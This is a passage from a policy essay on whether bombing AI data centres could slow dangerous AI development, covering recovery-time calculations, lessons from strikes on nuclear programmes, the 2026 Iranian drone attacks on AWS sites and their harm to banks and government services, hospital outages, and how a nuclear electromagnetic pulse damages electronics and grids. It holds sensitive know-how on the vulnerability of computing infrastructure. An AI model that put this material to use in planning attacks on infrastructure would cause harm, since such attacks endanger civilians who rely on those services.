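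Douillard and colleagues used small models, so their result does not prove that the method would work equally well in the largest runs. Epoch AI describes clusters that join several campuses as uncommon, although developers have demonstrated them below the largest scale. If the method works at that scale, losing one of ten sites slows the run by roughly a tenth, and the other nine can continue.

Burying the chips would protect them better, but it would add to the cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecasts that the leading system of 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware and draw 9 gigawatts, which is about $22 billion per gigawatt. Several billion dollars of excavation on top of that would deter a company, but probably not a government that believed its survival was at stake. Heat is a harder problem, because the cooling water would still have to reach the surface. The cooling equipment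 would therefore stay exposed, as would the power lines. An attack on them could stop the work for a long time, since large power transformers are slow to replace, but the owner would keep the chips.

Air defence makes an attack more expensive but does not rule it out. A country has a limited number of interceptors, and those guarding data centres cannot also guard air bases or cities. Cheap weapons can still get through, as Iranian drones did when they hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

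### A rough calculation of the delay

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the recovery time. Let *f* be the share of compute that an attack destroys, and *T* the time total compute normally takes to double.

The best current value of *T* is about nine months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The calculation needs the growth of the installed total, which can differ from the growth of sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, doubling every 7.6 months, but that year's growth still reflected an earlier surge in sales. The latest figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from November 2026, is growth of 2.6 times in a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months. If sales keep growing at their present rate, the total's doubling time will also settle at nine months.

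If compute before the attack is 1, it would grow to 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* months without an attack, so new chips would add 2^(*t*/*T*) − 1. If the attack doesn't disrupt chip production or deliveries, the attacked country has the surviving 1 − *f* plus all the new chips, and it returns to its pre-attack level after *T* × log₂(1 + *f*) months.

Growth may instead depend on how much compute survives, for example because the owner pays for new chips with income from the old ones. The surviving compute, a fraction 1 − *f* of the original, then doubles every *T* months and returns to the old level after *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) months.

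| Share of compute destroyed | Recovery if chip supply continues | Recovery if growth depends on what survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4% (the largest site in March 2026) | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 44% (every site Epoch AI had located by September 2026) | 5 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 30 months |
| 99% | 9 months | 60 months |

Destroying one site would barely reduce the world total, though it could seriously harm the company that owned it. Destroying 44% of that total would require attacks on 86 sites, which would amount to a large war.

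If chip supply continues, destroying all existing compute would delay the project by at most nine months, because at the present rate of growth companies install as much compute in nine months as in all the years before. The delay also shrinks over time, so two years after losing half its compute, the country would be only about a month behind where it would otherwise have been. If growth instead depends on the compute that survives, the delay is permanent.

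Both formulas are special cases of a general one that treats the share of compute destroyed and the supply of new chips separately. If only a share *s* of the planned deliveries arrives, compute returns to its old level after *T* × log₂(1 + *f*/*s*). With *s* = 1 this is the first formula, and with *s* = 1 − *f* it is the second. If an attacker destroys half the compute and an embargo stops 90% of new chips, recovery takes 23 months, compared with 5 months if all planned deliveries arrive.

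Most of this delay comes from the embargo. The country would normally take nine months to reach twice its present compute. It would take 12 months if bombs destroyed half its compute but its chip supply continued, and 31 months if nobody bombed it but it received only a tenth of the planned chips. This favours Yudkowsky's proposal, which includes controls on chip sales. A coalition that could cut off 90% of the supply would have much less need to bomb anything, at least while the country was still short of the compute it wanted. But the smuggling estimates for China suggest that such a tight embargo would be hard to enforce.

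For a single company or country, *f* and *T* have to be the values for that company or country. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, which gives a *T* of six months. If OpenAI lost half its compute, it would recover in three and a half to six months. China would probably take longer, because it has trouble buying or making advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

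Recovery time is also a poor measure of who is ahead. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute and China 10%, China would have to destroy 86% of American compute to bring the two level. If it destroyed half, the United States would still have more than three times as much as China.

### What the calculation leaves out

Chip factories are the biggest omission. According to Stanford HAI, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A war that stopped its factories would cut *s* close to zero for nearly everyone, and the recovery times above would no longer apply. It would also severely damage the rest of the world economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in semiconductor supply as the United States, so this would be an odd choice for China. Even with the factories intact, the victim might have to wait for chips, because American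 AI companies already cannot get enough of them, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). A government could give the victim priority, but the country's other companies would then get fewer chips.

New chips also need buildings, electricity, water and skilled staff. Clancy and Naugle model each of these as a separate limit with its own delay, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power. The first formula requires only that the data centres already planned open on time. Replacing the lost data centres any faster would take extra buildings. In its timelines, Epoch AI allows 150 days between the completion of a data centre's roof and the start of operation, which is about as long as the whole recovery in the 50% case.

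Better algorithms would shorten the delay. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued after an attack, a country whose growth depended on its surviving compute would regain its old capability in about four months instead of nine after a 50% loss of compute, and in 14 months instead of 30 after a 90% loss. Recovery would probably take longer than this, because researchers would have fewer computers for testing new algorithms.

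A government can also protect its most important project by taking compute from other users. Suppose the project uses a tenth of the country's compute, and an attack destroys half of the total, including half of the project's share. If the government gives the project a fifth of what remains, the project returns to its former size as soon as the transfer is complete, and customers of ordinary AI services bear the loss. This is realistic because much of the world's AI compute is currently outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI. An attacker who wants to stop one project may therefore have to destroy far more compute than the project uses.

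An attack might frighten the government into giving up the project, or convince it that the project was worth almost any sacrifice. No state is known to have bombed another's data centres to stop it from building a dangerous AI, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann assessed whether each known attack on nuclear facilities, from the Second World War to Israel's 2007 raid on Syria, had delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. An attack could do so directly, by destroying something the state could not easily replace, or indirectly, for instance by making foreign suppliers unwilling to help again. They found that some attacks caused delays while others achieved little, and they doubted that the conditions behind the successes would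 hold in Iran.

There are few such cases. Attackers presumably preferred facilities they thought they could destroy, which makes bombing look more effective than it would be against an average programme. Several of the attacks also took place during wars that disrupted the target in many other ways.

The most disputed case is the raid on Osirak in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built reactor. France never replaced it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to conclude that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to the bomb, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections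 that followed ended it. In her view, a preventive strike can increase the long-term danger from the state it hits.

Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam Hussein already wanted the bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) supports them with captured Iraqi records, finding that in the late 1970s he hoped nuclear weapons would let him fight a long conventional war against Israel. If so, he might eventually have used the reactor to build a bomb, and the raid gained Israel a decade. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. Dick Cheney, then the US secretary of defense, later thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making the job easier.

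These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A dictator can want a bomb for years without funding a serious programme to build one, and the raid seems to have changed how much Saddam was willing to spend. Nobody can establish how far he would have got with a reactor that French engineers and international inspectors were watching.

Syria is a better case for the attackers. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later judged to be very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult, but Syria apparently did not try in the more than three years before the war.

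The results in Iran are much less clear. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, the director of the CIA said that rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In the months after the attack, the IAEA could not verify where this material was. Iran was at war again by April 2026, so it is hard to separate the effect of the first bombing from that of the later fighting.

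The longest delays seem to have come when a country lost a single facility that it had built with foreign help and could not replace alone. By 2025 Iran could make its own centrifuges and had trained its own specialists, and its attackers could not agree on how long they had delayed its nuclear programme.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American AI industry is more like Iran's programme than Syria's in this respect, and it is far larger than either. It has dozens of big sites and thousands of people who know how to use them. China's industry is smaller but also has its own experts. Destroying one building would not end the American or the Chinese programme.

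An AI project's supply of equipment is more vulnerable than a nuclear programme's. A country that can make centrifuges can keep enriching uranium under sanctions, but almost nobody can make leading AI chips without TSMC. If none of TSMC's customers would resell chips to the attacked state, it would be in roughly the position Iraq was in when France declined to rebuild the Osirak reactor. This helps an attacker only if the United States, Taiwan and the other countries in the supply chain cooperate, which they would not do after an attack on the United States.

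AI projects are also harder to hide than nuclear ones, at least at present. Iran put an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, where the centrifuges needed at most a few megawatts. A large training project needs hundreds of times as much, so a government that wanted to rebuild in secret would have to use much smaller sites or wait for algorithms that needed less power. However, a developer may already have copied its model weights to another country, which is impossible with a reactor.

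Braut-Hegghammer's finding about motive applies only partly to AI. By her account, Iraq had no serious weapons programme before the raid, whereas companies are already building AI as fast as they can. Arnold expects the 14 largest publicly owned data-centre operators to invest nearly $750 billion in 2026. An attack could hardly create an ambition that already has so much funding, but it could change who pursues it. A government that had treated AI as ordinary business might take over the work, classify it and drop safety precautions that slowed it down. That would be worse for an attacker who feared loss of control over AI than for one who feared only a rival's success.

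The Iraqi and AI cases differ most in their timescales. In Iraq, ten years passed between the raid and the war that ended the nuclear programme. In AI, even the five-month delay in the 50% case would be nearly as long as the six-month American lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimated, so a state that fears being overtaken might think it worthwhile. A state that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether would have those five months to negotiate a treaty with the country it had bombed. It might have 30 months if it destroyed nearly everything and the victim struggled to buy chips.

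## What happened when data centres were hit, burned or went offline

Estimates of how long an attack would delay an AI project leave out the computers' other users. Most data centres do ordinary work, such as keeping bank accounts, storing medical records and running software for shops, airlines and ministries. Many organisations rent this capacity from a cloud provider, which owns the buildings and serves many customers from each one.

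In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. Uptime Institute counts this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes show how attacking a data centre can affect the people who depend on it, although Iran was not trying to stop a dangerous AI and the sites did general work for paying customers.

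### The drone strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone struck close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it.

AWS was slow to explain what had happened. Its first notice, copied in Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), described a local power problem. AWS then said that "objects" had struck its infrastructure. It confirmed the drones nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, according to the technology news site The Stack. Sources also differ on the time of the strikes. The first notice gave the start of the power problem as 4:51 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon in the UAE. *Iranian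 Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the strikes before sunrise, possibly because somebody mistook Pacific time for local time.

The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* quotes an AWS statement that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to equipment. In some places, the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Computers can therefore be lost even when the server hall survives an explosion.

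### Why the backup arrangements failed

AWS groups its data centres into regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and divides each region into availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, far enough from other zones that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. A careful customer runs copies of its software in two or three zones, so that another can take over if one fails.

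This works very well against accidents. If each zone were down for nine hours a year at random times, any given pair would be down together for only about half a minute a year. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and an enemy can hit several zones on the same day.

The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. A customer that had divided its work equally among the three would have needed 50% more capacity in each surviving zone after losing one. After losing two, it would have needed to triple its capacity in the last zone, while other customers were also looking for spare machines there.

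Many databases cannot run on one surviving copy. They keep three copies and accept a change only when two agree, because copies that lose contact with each other might otherwise record different balances for the same account. With two zones gone, the third copy may be intact but cannot safely take new entries. In its log of the outage, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the database company MongoDB advised customers to get their databases working again by adding voting copies in another region.

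Bahrain lost only one zone at first, a failure the system was built to survive. Some services shifted to the remaining zones, but others could not. The software company Kong tried to move its service to other zones in Bahrain and found that essential AWS services there were not responding, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). On 2 March it restored a read-only version. A hosting company had stored its backups in the same region as the originals, so it had to wait for AWS to repair both, according to a notice copied by the monitoring site IsDown (2026).

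### Banks, payments and government services

Businesses that reported disruption included three large UAE banks, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride and delivery app Careem, according to Tom's Hardware. The National reported that customers of several banks lost access to mobile apps and telephone banking. Losing both does more harm in the first days of a war, when people may be trying to pay for a flight out or send money to relatives.

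The timing makes it likely that the drone strikes contributed to the bank outages, but nobody outside the banks can say how much of the disruption they caused. The National could not establish whether the damage to AWS was behind the outages, and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption without mentioning AWS. But an unnamed source told Reuters that the AWS outage had affected some banking operations.

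On 24 March, after more drone attacks, AWS confirmed that its Bahrain region had been disrupted again. Journalists in the country found the government's online portal and several other services inaccessible, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), and the main telecommunications company apologised for a technical problem. AFP did not establish that the AWS disruption was the cause, but it is plausible because AWS had claimed in 2025 that more than 85% of the Bahraini government's computing work was in the cloud.

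The reports by Tom's Hardware, The National and AFP do not name a hospital or ambulance service among those affected, but this is weak evidence that none was. A banking app's failure is public within minutes, whereas a hospital that goes back to paper for a day may not tell anyone outside. According to RUSI, most governments do not know in detail which of their critical services depend on which cloud sites, so the effects might be hard to trace even in an official inquiry.

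### Eight months without a full recovery

AWS's first public estimate was that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. By late October neither region had fully recovered.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 March | Two of three zones down | One zone down |
| 24–26 March | Two zones still badly impaired | New disruption after drone attacks; MongoDB's customers can no longer alter their databases |
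| April | AWS expects recovery to take several months | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on all data held only in Bahrain |
| Late October | AWS still replacing equipment | AWS promises its next update for early 2027 |

AWS said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. It had tried every option for recovering the data, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which carried Reuters' account. Repairs to other bombed data centres might be faster. The war kept interrupting the work in Bahrain, and a company that can serve its customers from Europe has little reason to send engineers and expensive servers into range of more drones. A government that thought its survival depended on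 the site would accept more risk to repair it.

How a customer fared depended mostly on whether it had a copy of its data elsewhere. Within days of the Iranian strikes, AWS was urging customers to move their data to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that most left before their data became unrecoverable. They had about a month to do so, because by 1 April MongoDB was warning that customers in Bahrain could neither move their databases nor restore them from backups there.

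Laws in Gulf states require organisations to keep sensitive data inside the country, which makes it harder to move that data to safety in a crisis, according to *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Such rules often cover health, bank and government records, whose loss would harm people most. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests that Gulf states should store copies outside the region while keeping legal control of them. Estonia already does this with a "data embassy" in Luxembourg.

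An outage marked "resolved" may still be continuing, so statistics that rely on that label can be wrong. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on a monitoring site, marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April after 49 days, although the region was still offline. MongoDB marked its own incident resolved in September but said in the same notice that the problem was continuing.

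### What Iran claimed and what it threatened next

Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Fars news agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to reveal what such centres did for the enemy's military and intelligence services. The claim is odd because Bahrain was the one location where AWS reported no direct hit. AWS declined to comment on the claim. The US military does use AWS, and several news organisations have reported that it ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS to help plan strikes on Iran. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the more sensitive government work stays in data centres on American soil, but that some contractors' data may have been affected.

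RUSI's analysts think that Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose but that it did not know whether they held any military work, which also matters for whether they were lawful targets. They suggest that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and warn companies that help the American military. These aims depend on civilians noticing the damage. A state that bombed a data centre only to delay an AI project would want civilians to notice as little as possible, because it would lose support abroad with every bank or clinic that stopped working.

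On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported that nobody had independently verified the claim. If it is true, the missiles hit an AWS region that had already been offline for more than three months, but they may have destroyed disks from which AWS still hoped to recover data.

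In April, Iran also threatened to strike Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also involves threats against AI data centres, but Iran made no demand about AI. It wanted to protect its electricity supply, and it chose the campus because it was valuable and within range.

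The threats continued in October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who supplied money, land or energy to AI firms that aided attacks on Iran. According to *Hạ tầng số hơn 2.000 tỷ USD của Mỹ*, on the Vietnamese site Báo Mới, the secretary of Iran's security council warned that American data centres and cables in the Gulf could be destroyed if the war resumed, but added that Iran had not yet singled any out.

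So far none of this has stopped construction. More than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf have generally gone ahead despite sharply higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Stargate UAE was still expected to open its first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. But some boards have become more cautious about new commitments, and two Gulf AI companies have announced plans to harden their sites. The UAE is also considering spreading most of a planned five-gigawatt campus across the country. An attack meant to slow AI development could likewise push developers towards sites that are harder to destroy, the kind of hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce.

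### The fire in Daejeon

A single peacetime fire did comparable damage to the South Korean government. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that ran much of the state's computing. Workers had been moving the batteries, which supplied the servers with backup power. The fire burned for about 22 hours. It destroyed 96 government systems, and officials switched off more than 500 others because the cooling had failed.

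The government first announced that it had lost 647 systems, then corrected the number to 709 two weeks later. The first count was wrong because the software that kept the full inventory had been in the same building. RUSI's warning that governments do not know what depends on which data centre was true here.

South Koreans lost access to the main government services portal, digital identity cards and the post office's banking and parcel services shortly before Chuseok, one of the country's biggest holidays. People could still phone the emergency number, but South Korean media reported that texts and video calls to it did not work. This could matter a great deal to someone who is deaf or hiding from an attacker. Most of the disruption was less serious, and offices went back to paper where they could.

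The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, a storage system where civil servants kept their working documents. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building, because officials had considered it too large to back up. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had told its staff to keep everything there. Model weights take up far less space, so their size would not prevent an AI developer from keeping copies elsewhere.

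Restoring every system took about three months, even though South Korea was at peace, had its engineers and suppliers close by, and could move some systems to another government centre in Daegu. A backup site in Gongju had been planned for years but was not yet in service. The Daejeon and Bahrain cases suggest that organisations with a working copy elsewhere can recover from losing a data centre in days, while those without one need months.

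### Hospitals without their computers

On 19 July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The outage provides the best measurement of how many hospitals can lose computing at once.

Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured the effects in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). They used scans of the parts of American hospital networks that are visible from the internet to find services that disappeared that day. Of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, 759 (34%) had a disruption. The team identified 1,098 lost services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, such as access to medical records or the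 monitoring of babies during labour. Most of the services came back within six hours.

CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected hospitals used its software. It also pointed out that an outage in Microsoft's cloud at about the same time could explain some of the failures. These objections matter for deciding who was to blame, but they matter less here because a failure in Microsoft's cloud would also show that hospitals depend on shared computing. A more important limitation is that the researchers could see only what hospitals expose to the internet, so they may have missed failures inside the buildings. They also did not measure whether any patient was harmed.

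Research on ransomware comes closer to answering that question. Attackers encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them, so hospital staff lose records, test results and scheduling, much as they would if the data centre holding them had been destroyed. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied attacks on American hospitals in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Normally, about three in 100 Medicare patients admitted to hospital die there. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

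These estimates come from a fairly small number of attacks and leave out younger patients. But the mechanism is believable, because a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies, old scans or blood test from that morning will sometimes make a worse decision, and every decision will take longer.

When ransomware disrupts a hospital, neighbouring hospitals usually absorb some of its patients. An earlier study by Dameff and colleagues, *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments* (2023), documented this after an attack on a large hospital group in San Diego in 2021. At two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the median time in the waiting room went from 21 to 31 minutes. If a strike on a cloud region disabled most of a city's hospitals at once, few nearby hospitals would be able to take their patients.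 The death rate could then be higher than in the ransomware studies, but nobody has measured such a case.

During the heatwave of July 2022, both data centres used by Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, overheated and failed. Staff worked on paper and postponed operations, and it took weeks to restore everything. The trust's own review identified one patient who had suffered moderate harm. That is mild for such a large failure, probably largely because the trust's buildings still had electricity and London's other hospitals were working normally.

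### A site that only trains AI

A data centre used only for training AI has no outside customers. If a missile destroyed it, people inside and nearby could die, but no bank or hospital would lose its records. A strike on such a site would therefore do less direct harm to civilians than the losses in the Gulf and Daejeon suggest. Those losses are a better guide to what would happen if the attacker hit the wrong site, or one that also served outside customers.

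Both are realistic. AWS sold computing to Gulf banks and to the American military under one brand, and RUSI's analysts doubt that any military can reliably find out which customers use which building. AI sites are easier to recognise, but many of their chips can also serve customers. As businesses and clinics come to rely on AI services, losing those chips will become more like losing AWS's servers. Even after a perfectly accurate strike, civilians could lose some services if the government then requisitioned commercial chips for its project.

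The Gulf cases are also weak evidence about the effects of a large campaign. AWS's customers could move because the company's other regions were intact and had room for them. If a provider loses a share *f* of its capacity and tries to keep every customer, the load on each surviving machine rises by a fraction *f*/(1 − *f*). Losing 1% adds about 1% to the load, which a company can absorb fairly easily. Losing 44%, the share of the world's AI compute at sites that Epoch AI had located by September 2026, would add 79%. Few providers keep that much capacity idle, so most would have to choose which customers to disconnect.

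## What a nuclear electromagnetic pulse does to electronics, power grids and satellites

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which reaches the ground everywhere out to the horizon as seen from the explosion. Data centres, hospitals and the power grid they share would all receive it at once, whereas a missile or drone damages the building it hits. According to FERC, the US energy regulator, people on the ground would feel no blast, shock or radiation. Engineers generally consider the pulse itself harmless to the human body, so the harm to people would come from machines that stop working.

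The last high-altitude nuclear explosions took place in 1962, when most electronic equipment still used vacuum tubes. Forecasts of how a pulse would affect a modern country therefore rely on those few tests, laboratory experiments, computer models and the effects of solar storms.

### How the explosion produces the pulse

The pulse has three phases, E1, E2 and E3, which arise in different ways and threaten different equipment. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (2010) is the most detailed public account of E1. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky of Metatech, a Californian consultancy, wrote it for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

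E1 begins with gamma rays, which carry about a thousandth of the weapon's energy. They travel through near-vacuum until they reach denser air, mostly 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in the same direction. Together the electrons form a brief, large electric current, which emits a radio wave much as the current in a transmitting aerial does. The wave and the gamma rays both move at the speed of light, so each layer of air strengthens the wave as it passes. The gamma rays also make the air conduct electricity, which limits how strong the field can become.

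The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard E1 test pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre in about five billionths of a second and has a width of 23 billionths. This is close to the worst case. In one example mapped by Savage and colleagues, the average peak across the exposed region was about a tenth of the highest.

By one estimate, E1 from a 500-kiloton explosion delivers only about 1,460 kilowatt-hours to the ground over the whole region, which is what an American household uses in 53 days. It can still do damage because it arrives so quickly and because modern electronics contain parts so small that very little energy can destroy them.

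E2 follows E1 and lasts up to about a second. It comes from scattered gamma rays and gamma rays produced by neutrons. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, compares it to a nearby lightning strike and expects it to have no effect on the transmission system. This prediction assumes that lightning protection still works after E1. Engineers often study the phases separately, so they know less about how damage from one phase might worsen the effects of the next.

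E3 begins when the explosion's huge, expanding ball of electrically charged debris pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside. Heated, charged air then rises across the field and disturbs it again. These slow changes last from seconds to minutes and create a weak electric field in the ground.

| Phase | Duration | Field at the worst place on the ground | Main threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | About a millionth of a second | 50,000 volts per metre | Electronics, especially on long cables, and power-line insulators |
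| E2 | Up to about a second | 100 volts per metre | Similar to nearby lightning |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Long power lines and the transformers at their ends |

A field of 24 volts per kilometre is about two million times weaker than the E1 peak, but the voltage it produces adds up along a power line, reaching 4,800 volts over 200 kilometres. If the line and its earth connections had a total resistance of ten ohms, a figure chosen for illustration, this would drive 480 amperes through them. By contrast, Savage and colleagues found that the E1 voltage hardly grows once a line is about a kilometre long, because the signal weakens as it travels along the wire.

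The E3 current changes so slowly that it acts as direct current in transformers, which are built for alternating current. It pushes a transformer's iron core to its magnetic limit during half of every cycle. The transformer then heats up, distorts the current passing through it and lowers the voltage of the surrounding grid. The grid may collapse within minutes even if no equipment has broken, in which case operators can restart it. If large power transformers overheat and fail, the outage could last much longer, because manufacturers build replacements to order and delivery commonly takes two years or more.

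### From a strong field to a damaged chip

A standard illustration of E1 starts with a piece of metal one centimetre long. The voltage that a field induces in a short conductor is roughly the field multiplied by the length:

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts.

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) uses this figure and then considers how the building around a device shields it. Engineers measure shielding in decibels, as 20 times the base-ten logarithm of the field outside divided by the field inside. A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 decibels, which cuts the field tenfold to 5,000 volts per metre and leaves about 50 volts in the same centimetre of metal. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a useful amount.

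Fifty volts may not destroy a chip, even though many chips run on about one volt. Whether a voltage destroys a part depends on how much current it can drive, for how long, and where that current goes. A person who walks across a carpet can deliver a shock of several thousand volts to a computer, and manufacturers include small protective circuits because this happens often.

The voltage that electronics can withstand depends heavily on how long the pulse lasts. When Metatech tested power-grid controls for a congressional commission, one well-protected electronic relay, a device that disconnects a faulty line, survived the strongest fast pulse the testers could produce, although they had to restart it at one point. That pulse lasted about 50 billionths of a second and reached several thousand volts. A pulse a thousand times longer damaged some of the relay's connections at 600 volts. Heat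 has little time to spread during a very short pulse, so damage depends mostly on the pulse's total energy. During a longer pulse, a part may survive if it sheds heat fast enough.

The one-centimetre example also leaves out the cables. A metal building does little to protect a computer if an unprotected wire carries the pulse inside. Savage and colleagues calculated average voltages of 380 to 780, depending on the scenario, for a 100-metre control cable lying on the ground, and about 2,000 to 6,000 for a 100-metre overhead power line. The voltage also depends on the wire's direction, because only the part of the field parallel to the wire drives current along it. Fibre-optic cables without metal carry none of this current, and surge protectors can divert it before it reaches the electronics.

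A pulse can also open an unintended path across a device's power supply, and the device's normal current can then burn out a part that the pulse alone would not have damaged. In other cases the pulse only corrupts data or freezes a program, and switching the machine off and on again fixes it. Such a fault is more serious if the machine controls a boiler or a safety system in a building with nobody there to restart it.

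In the tests that Savage and colleagues describe, damage usually began at several thousand volts, but some equipment failed below 1,000 and some survived the strongest pulses the testers could apply. Old electromechanical relays withstood 8,000 volts. Engineers often could not predict which part would fail first or estimate the failure voltage to within a factor of ten. The tests are also imperfect because technicians usually send a pulse into one socket at a time, whereas a real pulse would enter through every cable at once.

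### Hawaii and Kazakhstan, 1962

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, some streetlights went out and a microwave telephone link failed. Engineers later estimated that about 14 amperes was enough to make the affected strings of streetlights fail, and that the pulse could have induced 140 amperes. The pulse is therefore a plausible cause of the streetlight failures. Most of Hawaii's equipment kept working.

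The mild outcome in Hawaii, which people who doubt the danger sometimes cite, is weak evidence of what would happen to a modern continent. Hawaii was near the horizon as seen from the explosion, where the field was much weaker than at its peak. The islands had no long transmission lines for E3 to act on, and their equipment was far tougher than today's. The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, says that modern integrated circuits are about a million times more sensitive to E1 than the electronics of the early 1960s. That comparison does not imply a million times as much damage, because it concerns components, and a complete device also has a case, filters and surge protection.

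The Soviet Union carried out its own tests over Kazakhstan in October and November 1962, above land with long power and telephone lines. Most of what Savage and colleagues report about the effects comes from a 1994 talk by the Russian physicist Vladimir Loborev. An overhead communication line failed, as did a buried one more than 600 kilometres from the point below the explosion. Insulators broke on a power line, short-circuiting it, and some of the wires fell to the ground. Diesel generators and radar equipment also failed.

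A metre or two of soil protects a cable well against E1, so engineers think the slower part of the pulse contributed to the buried line's failure. The generators matter because a pulse might disable the backup power of hospitals and data centres along with the grid. But a summary presented three decades later cannot show how many generators survived, and modern ones have different controls and protection from the Soviet models of 1962.

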